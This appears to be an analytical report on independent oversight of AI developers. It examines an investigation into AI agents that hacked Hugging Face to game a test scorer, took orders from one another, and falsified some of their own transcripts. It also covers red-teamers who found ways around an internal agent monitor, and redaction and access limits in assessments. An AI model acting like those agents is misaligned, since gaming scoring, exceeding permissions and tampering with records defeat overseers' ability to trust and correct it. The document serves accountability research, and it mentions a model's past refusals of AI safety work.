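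| 5 and 6 August | The same set, about 285 | 1.2 million entries | The agents' reasoning about ethics and the basic kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | The course of the agents' large joint projects, and how complete the data were |

The 1.2 million entries represent far fewer messages, because the agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as an entry. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and think that the entries they could not classify contain a few thousand more. The entries came from a store of about 20 million files and directories. OpenAI extracted everything in it that began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. The investigators then examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded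 that they did not look like deliberate communication.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find out how the break-in happened but a poor way to learn how the agents organised themselves, since an agent that spent three days assigning work to others might never mention Hugging Face. Because the selection was targeted, it also can't be used to estimate what percentage of all the transcripts show a particular behaviour.

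The 285 transcripts also captured less of the relevant activity than they appeared to. The investigators took 15 random messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three to transcripts in the set. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the search with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

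On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data, but said they could go ahead with what they had if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take substantial time. The investigators' second draft, on 7 August, warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then collected a more complete set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back. It had selected the transcripts with one simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board between 7 and 13 July. An outsider can judge this rule because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of which agents mattered.

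Before the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments and was one of the group's main organisers. They also learned only then that some agents had successfully tampered with the records of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published on 7 August, the statement "we found no successful tampering" would have described their search accurately but misled readers about what had happened.

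The investigators' written warning about missing data probably helped them get the data. A developer about to publish its own account has a reason to avoid an outside report saying that most of the relevant activity may be missing from the data, and supplying the evidence is one way to get that warning removed.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The investigators tested whether the final set of transcripts was complete by tracing messages on the message board back to it. They drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message but not the action, for example because the transcript ended too early. It found no author for the remaining message. The report's table of these cases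 adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.

The investigators estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because the agents' working environments sometimes restarted and lost recent activity, and some transcripts break off.

The best estimate from the sample is that 99 per cent of messages came from agents in the set. With one miss in 100, the upper limit on the share of missing messages is about 4.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the sample supports only the claim that slightly more than 95 per cent are covered. "Well over" fairly describes the best estimate but is a little stronger than that limit supports. For the transcripts' own record, 93 in 100 gives a best estimate of 93 per cent and a lower limit of about 87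 per cent. The investigators had some support for this figure from another method, which put the activity lost to restarts at 3 to 4 per cent.

Both figures are shares of messages, not of agents. A sample of this kind will almost certainly include an agent that posted 2,000 messages and miss one that read the board for a day and posted twice. The set could therefore account for 99 per cent of the messages and still lack a fair number of agents that posted little. The investigators' count of roughly 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts the search returned, and any agent the search missed would add to it.

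The check also cannot detect communication that never reached the main board. The agents had other channels, some outside OpenAI. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the software store. The investigators write that this fits their understanding, but they did not look into it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had selected nearly all the transcripts because the agents in them had used the main board, so a group that communicated only elsewhere would probably be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

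OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By its own account, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, so they could have deleted messages before then. The investigators considered this unlikely because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

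### Investigating agents with agents

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR had evaluated in June. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to search every transcript for twelve kinds of conduct, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches. They checked what they could by hand and admit that they had to defer to the AI to a substantial extent.

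They knew of several errors the AI had made. While preparing one graph, it overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. "It was very credulous", Wijk said in a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express.

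Errors of this kind all bias the results in the same direction, so averaging over more transcripts doesn't remove them. The investigators suspected that the AI's selection of anecdotes made the agents look more honest than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated too. They could not rule out that the AI had lied to them. Interviewing an employee about a colleague has the same weakness, but here the AI also wrote the notes. Having a different developer's model read a sample of the transcripts would have given a partly independent check.

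The AI's work was much more reliable where somebody could check it against a known answer. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had the AI estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and comparing each with its estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for why an agent joined an attack.

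The agents had also falsified at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, so that some recorded actions did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They treat 96 as a minimum because the search missed at least one case they already knew about. They looked for subtler or larger alterations and found none, but successful tampering might leave nothing to find. Their best argument against undetected tampering is that they would expect to see some attempts between crude tests and a perfect forgery, and they saw none.

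### Which findings stay within the evidence

The investigators mostly chose their verbs carefully. The next table sorts some of their main statements by wording.

| Kind of wording | Statement | What it rests on | Does it stay within the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We found" | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Board records, transcripts and an AI search | Yes, as approximate counts |
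| "We found" | No agent tried to alert a human | An AI search of every transcript | Yes, as the result of a search |
| "We found" | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | AI searches of 10 to 30 transcripts | Yes for "often", no for agents in general |
| "We believe" | Agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone | Reading, without experiments | Only in part |
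| "OpenAI stated" | The main model was a research model not intended for release | OpenAI's word | Yes, because the report names the source |
| "OpenAI attested" | No critical steps were missing from the days before 7 July | OpenAI's word | Yes, for the same reason |
| "We cannot rule out" | Agents altered transcripts without detection | Failed searches for such cases | Yes |
| "We cannot rule out" | GPT-5.6 Sol misled the investigators | No sign of lying, but little ability to detect it | Yes |

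In the detailed section on ethics, Wijk and colleagues write that agents "often" stated that they were doing something unintended, and that no agent in the sample had decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Near the start of the report they write, without "often", that "Agents realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". The sample was small. If no agent in 30 random transcripts thought the attack was allowed, up to about 10 per cent of all agents could still have thought so. For a sample of 10, the limit is about 26 per cent. The general statement is probably true of most of the agents, but the evidence does not show that it is true of all of them.

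The summary also leaves out the word "likely" from the claim about collective achievement. In the body of the report, even long-running agents "likely" could not have reached certain milestones alone, and a footnote adds that this is hard to know without further experiments. The claim is justified without "likely" for one kind of milestone. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own run so that others could learn from the result, and an agent that has stopped running can't use what it learned. For the other milestones, nobody tested what one agent could do with the same time and computing power.

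The evidence for the attack's motive is weaker than the finding's place in the summary suggests. The AI classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 per cent as mainly wanting to understand the scoring and about 30 per cent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, which is about as strong a claim as this evidence allows.

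In answer to the question OpenAI added, the investigators say that the test did contribute, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This is very plausible, and the agents' written reasoning supports it. But the agreed scope let the investigators examine the test as a possible cause but not the training. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from each other, and the investigators could not pursue this. A reader who sees only one cause discussed may easily conclude that it was the main one.

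The investigators use "we cannot rule out" for possibilities that would affect their findings to very different degrees. They apply it to the chance that a few agents were copies of some third model, which would hardly change their account, and to the chance that their own analyst deceived them, which could change much of it. The phrase doesn't indicate how likely either possibility is, so readers have to look at the reasons given with it.

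Press reports dropped some of these qualifications. The investigators had searched for cases in which an agent considered alerting a human and found between three and six, depending on which hits were genuine. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) gave the number as "only six" of 1,300 transcripts. The Indian Express reported that the agents had "successfully figured out how to cover up evidence of their actions". The agents had run small tests of ways to falsify new records, but the investigators found no case in which an agent removed existing evidence.

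OpenAI's own report, published the same day, may not independently corroborate the investigators' findings. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis and that CrowdStrike, a security company, had helped validate key findings. The investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face, so a statement that appears in both reports may have only one source. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. The date the attack ended is better supported, because Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July and the agents' transcripts show them losing it then.

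### Objections to the terms, and the replies

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, Greenblatt's own organisation, sharply criticised the investigation's scope. He told the New York Times that it "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thought that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He seems right, because judging whether it could happen again requires knowing how far the agents got inside OpenAI and whether the safeguards now work, and the agreed questions cover neither.

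Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI had limited the scope, why it had not given them the main model, and why it had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. If that last figure comes from the investigators' estimate, it may overstate what OpenAI failed to preserve. They estimated that their transcripts lacked somewhat less than a tenth of the activity on the board, partly because of restarts, and did not establish how much of the missing activity OpenAI still had somewhere.

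OpenAI did not answer these points individually in its statement to the New York Times. A spokesperson said that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report, that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry", and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. OpenAI presumably set the limits partly to protect trade secrets, since it cited intellectual property for many of its redactions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, responded to that kind of argument in the same Times story. She said that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property.

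The investigators defended the arrangement more warmly than most of its critics did. They wrote that OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming during an unusually busy period, that the company had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. The two return visits are good evidence for this view, because a company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first draft, when the investigators knew far less.

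In a footnote, the investigators also disclose that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a future incident. They say this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR and Redwood had a second review under way at OpenAI at the time, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR depends on developers for access, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their fees. The admission is unusually frank, and the report is not flattering to OpenAI, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without that pressure.

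The outside investigation also happened only because of OpenAI's goodwill. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, two analysts at the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. Such a body could have demanded the records from after 13 July and a supervised test of the main model, but it would still have needed a trustworthy way to review 1,300 transcripts that are too long for people to read.

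## What assessors know but may not publish

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Readers therefore knew less than the investigators, and this limit is separate from the gaps in the investigators' own evidence.

In the earlier example, the developer kept assessors out of ten of its 50 deployments, so they had no basis for a statement about those ten. Now suppose it lets them examine all 50 but removes the test results and the description of the monitoring program from their report. The assessors have good grounds for writing that all 50 deployments have monitoring, but readers can't check whether "monitoring" means a program that reads every transcript or a label on a settings page. Limits on what assessors can publish, unlike limits on what they can see, don't weaken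 their conclusion, but readers have to trust the assessors' competence and honesty.

Limits on what assessors may publish can also hide what they were unable to check. If a developer let an assessor examine only 40 of its 50 deployments and could delete the sentence disclosing this, readers would think the assessor's conclusion covered all 50. Developers should therefore have the least power over the part of a report that describes the assessor's access.

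### METR's four criteria for redactions

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it also judged Anthropic's redactions in the public versions. It set out four criteria for this in October 2025 and used them again in March 2026, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Relatively small passages on data filtering, training, differences between model generations and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
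| Justification | Does METR agree with the public reasons? | Yes; the reasons were misuse and commercial sensitivity | Mostly, with comments on two labels |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Two items mattered to METR's assessment | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

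Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in March as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR could make these small corrections only because it had read the redacted text.

METR's wording of the materiality criterion is too narrow, because a redaction can matter as much to an agreement as to a disagreement. In October, METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk also applied to Opus 4.1. METR disclosed this, so its practice was better than its definition. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about the differences between its models. The final public report mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how far it had scaled up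 Opus 4 but omits the figure, so readers know what kind of evidence METR had.

The criteria cover only passages cut from a document, but much of what an assessor learns was never in the document. In March, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the public report. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. METR listed the objection as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that unpublished evidence changed METR's mind, though they don't learn the cause.

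Anthropic also checked METR's own reviews for confidential information before publication. This led to no changes in October. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and disclosed the change.

An assessor may also have reviewed a newer text than the public has. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published both versions of the review and recommended the earlier one, because Anthropic had not yet updated the public report. If METR had published only the later version, readers would not have been warned about the dropped issues, which were still in the public report.

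### What readers can infer from a redaction summary

The August report on the Hugging Face attack opens with a redaction summary, a short statement about whether the redactions mattered. METR included similar summaries in two documents about Anthropic that it published on 5 November 2026. For both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

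METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states in its summary that it describes every redaction important to METR's conclusions. The summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also promises to describe redactions, but adds that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It says METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

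A summary shows that the company had a right to redact and that the assessor was free to mention it. It doesn't show that the company hid anything damaging, because deleting a single figure could lead to the same kind of statement. Its wording is more informative. METR writes that it could "freely share our highest-level conclusions about risk" in the acceleration study, so if METR is honest, Anthropic removed the reasons for the verdict without changing it.

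The meaning of a missing summary of redactions depends on the assessor's contract. If an assessor is free to disclose redactions and always does so, a report without a summary probably has no important redactions. If the contract forbids any mention of redactions, even a heavily redacted report will have no summary, so readers can't infer anything from its absence. Assessors should therefore publish their contract terms with their findings at the latest, and preferably before anyone knows what the findings are.

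### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

In the acceleration study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and the team inside the company was equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers. The team interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

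METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It based this judgment on all the evidence, and its staff did not all agree on it.

One part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty within METR's chosen method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered about as much as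 the uncertainty within it.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees estimated their own gain from the newest internal model at around 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

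Outsiders can partly check METR's index-based estimate of 1.9. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders have much less information for checking METR's statement that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. That statement matters more for the future than the estimate does, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the study at length.

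METR's access also limited what it could conclude about bottlenecks. Passages quoted by thezvi show that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, so METR may have missed a bottleneck. METR says that its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of METR's data, leaving only a summary, so readers cannot judge precisely how much METR was missing.

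### The public and private versions of one estimate

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after reading both the public and private versions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR added that the redactions limited its ability to give more detailed estimates.

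Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

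The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not exactly false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about whether the true figure was above or below 2. Readers of the public report alone could not have noticed the omission. METR could report the understatement without publishing the evidence behind it, which shows how an assessor can help readers even under heavy redaction. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

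### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that an explanation of what is driving the speed-up is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

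The roadmap argument is strong for a specific technique. If one change to training had made it much more efficient, publishing that change could let every competitor copy it within months. The argument is weaker for evidence that shows only how fast Anthropic is moving, though even the news that an approach works can help a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each kind of evidence was redacted. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and would have wanted to protect its commercial secrets even if it had no safety concern. Its willingness to redact is therefore poor evidence for the safety reason, though that reason may still be true.

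Six weeks before the study appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, developers can learn from each other's safety work, outside scientists can contribute to safety standards, and it is easier to identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. She considers the August report on Hugging Face fairly successful in this respect, even though it omitted the investigators' prompts and code. She told its readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

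METR admits that the November study falls short of this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine them. Redacting such evidence does more harm than redacting a simple count, because two honest experts could read it and disagree. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The study made METR's conclusions public, but less than half of its best evidence.

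A second group of assessors could examine the redacted evidence and reach its own verdict without publishing it. If the group agreed with METR, readers would depend less on one organisation's judgment. A legislature could also demand the full report, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

On 15 October, while the study was under way, Anthropic announced narrower redaction rights for METR's work as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content. McCandlish described the November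 study as separate from this arrangement.

### Apollo Research and what employees say

Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Under its terms with OpenAI, it may publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview only if OpenAI attests to the statement or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

Suppose an employee says that monitoring was off for a weekend in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the statement with independent support. If it has no logs, it has to ask OpenAI. An attestation from OpenAI would let Apollo publish the statement, but all the support for the statement would still come from inside OpenAI.

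The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken about another team's work. But it blocks unfavourable statements more often than favourable ones, because companies are more willing to attest to what makes them look good. Some unfavourable statements are also hard to confirm independently. For example, there may be no record of a manager telling staff in a corridor to hurry the safety tests.

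Apollo's right to report a refusal partly makes up for this. OpenAI could otherwise keep a statement out of the report by not answering. If Apollo reports the refusal, readers might learn that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring in June, which gives the next assessor something to look into. The refusal does not show that the employee was right, because OpenAI should also refuse to attest to a false statement. A request for attestation can also expose the employee if only three people knew about the weekend. Apollo could reduce that risk by including the question among several others and asking about the event without mentioning an interview.

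### Leaving an assessment without public notice

A company that withdraws from an assessment can keep its entire participation out of the public report, whereas redaction removes only part of a report. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at individual companies, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Under the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), a participating company could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether the report includes every company that started.

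Companies with unfavourable results have more reason to withdraw from an assessment. Suppose ten developers join, three receive unfavourable findings, and two of those three withdraw. Readers see eight developers, one with an unfavourable finding, so the rate appears to be 12.5 per cent when it was 30. The published findings could all be correct and still make the industry look better than it is.

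If readers knew that two of the ten developers had left, they could calculate worst-case limits, as with the unreachable deployments. Between one and three of the ten would have unfavourable findings, depending on the findings for the two that left. When developers withdraw silently, readers cannot calculate these limits because they do not know anyone is missing.

A company's right to withdraw can affect a report even if no company uses it. An assessor who knows that a harsh paragraph may make a company withdraw, along with all its data, has a reason to soften the paragraph. The companies that stay may then look better as well.

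METR may have had a good reason to accept these terms. A company might refuse to join if it could not leave quietly, and an assessment of several companies that can do so could still produce more evidence than an assessment of one company that cannot. But letting companies leave quietly especially weakens a conclusion about the whole industry, because that conclusion depends on which companies are included.

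The terms of METR's March 2026 review were better in one respect. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but METR was free to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used its veto, people could have noticed that the review was missing.

Medical journals have dealt with a similar problem since 2005 by requiring researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Assessors could publish the list of participating companies at the start. If the companies won't allow that, assessors can at least state in the report that participants were free to withdraw without notice, so that readers don't assume the report covers every company that joined.

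## What access AI developers give and which conclusions it permits

The contract between an AI developer and an assessor determines what the assessor may see and publish. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier (most capable) models. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. With each kind of access, an assessor can support some conclusions about whether a developer keeps its promises, but not others.

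### Five rungs of access

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to publish a risk report with every new model, test the model for dangerous abilities before release, put safeguards on any dangerous model, and monitor every agent the developer uses internally. The next table lists levels of access from least to most, starting with documents anyone can read and ending with a permanent presence inside the company.

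| Access | Strongest conclusion about compliance | A claim it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer published a report for every model it announced | That it ran the tests the reports describe |
| The released model | The public product had safeguards on the days of the check, and they blocked the harmful requests the assessor tried | That the developer tested the model before release |
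| Unreleased models | The version supplied stayed below the framework's danger threshold in the assessor's tests | That the developer released that same version |
| Internal records and staff | The developer followed its testing and monitoring procedures in the cases and period examined | That it still follows them |
| Continuous presence | The developer followed those procedures throughout the stay, in the areas open to the assessor | That it hid nothing outside those areas |

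Public documents are better for refuting a claim of compliance than for supporting one. Anyone can show that a developer broke its promise if a required report is missing. But Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company withheld a bad result, so readers still have to trust the reports that are published.

An assessor with access to an unreleased model can study abilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought. But a developer can change a system between testing and launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own outside testers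 had confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's statement that the safeguards worked at launch.

Tests of a finished model also do not show how training shaped it. Apollo Research argues that such tests are not enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer does not share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what they miss. During one phase of training, OpenAI's model o3 became more likely to remark in its reasoning that it might be in a test, with the rate rising from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the final version could have measured the second figure but would not have known that training had raised it.

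Internal access can expose violations that the developer doesn't know about. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which would probably then escape monitoring. Because of a bug, the system also didn't monitor helper agents started by other agents. If a developer had promised to monitor every agent, it would have been breaking that promise without knowing it, and its documents would have described the monitoring as its engineers intended it to work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on similar work at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities.

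The main argument for continuous presence is that a three-week review in March can't detect a change that an engineer makes in May. Continuous presence has precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read internal transcripts and interviewed staff but could not run the main model, whereas any customer can run a released model. An assessor should therefore list what they could and could not access instead of describing the access as "deep".

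### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Besides access, the level depends on how long the audit lasts and whether its conclusion would hold if the developer were lying.

| Level | Length | Access | Resistance to deception | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
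| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface for sending requests and reading outputs; a few internal documents; signed statements | Takes the company's statements largely at face value | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, and interviews across departments | Can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
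| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the full models and their training data, with authority to examine any system, process or decision | Can expose most concealment, but not sabotage of the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records across the company's computers, tests of the hardware, and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Should hold even against a well-funded and determined cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

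The last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

They also give examples of what an auditor could conclude. At AAL-1, the auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment, after repeating the company's own tests. The auditor would need AAL-3 to say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because that requires accounting for all of the company's computing power.

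Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the highest level of practice at the time, reached by some very recent assessments. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some later work has gone partly beyond AAL-1. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, for instance, drew on internal data and staff interviews. But it addressed one question, whereas auditors at AAL-2 also look at company practices more broadly and check that the models they examined are the ones in use.

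A single level can hide uneven access. An assessor might have AAL-2 access to documents, AAL-1 access to models, and only six days to use either. Readers would learn more from those three facts than from one overall level.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the auditing standard ISA 705 as a precedent. Under that standard, however, a refusal alone does not justify an adverse opinion.

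### How compliance reviews turn a promise into a test

Access to a company's files doesn't settle what would count as keeping a promise. Homewood and colleagues deal with this in their design for compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They sort the evidence into four tiers. The promise to monitor every internal agent shows the difference between them:

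- Structural sources show how the company means to govern itself. An organisation chart might name the person responsible for monitoring.
- Procedural sources show how it puts those intentions into practice, such as a manual that lists which agents the monitor covers.
- Operational sources show what staff do. A reviewer could interview analysts or follow one alert from start to finish.
- Technical sources come from the systems themselves, such as logs or the reviewer's own tests.

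A reviewer with only structural sources can establish that the company assigned someone a task, but not that the person did it. Homewood and colleagues accept that such a review gives limited assurance, though it costs little and exposes little confidential information.

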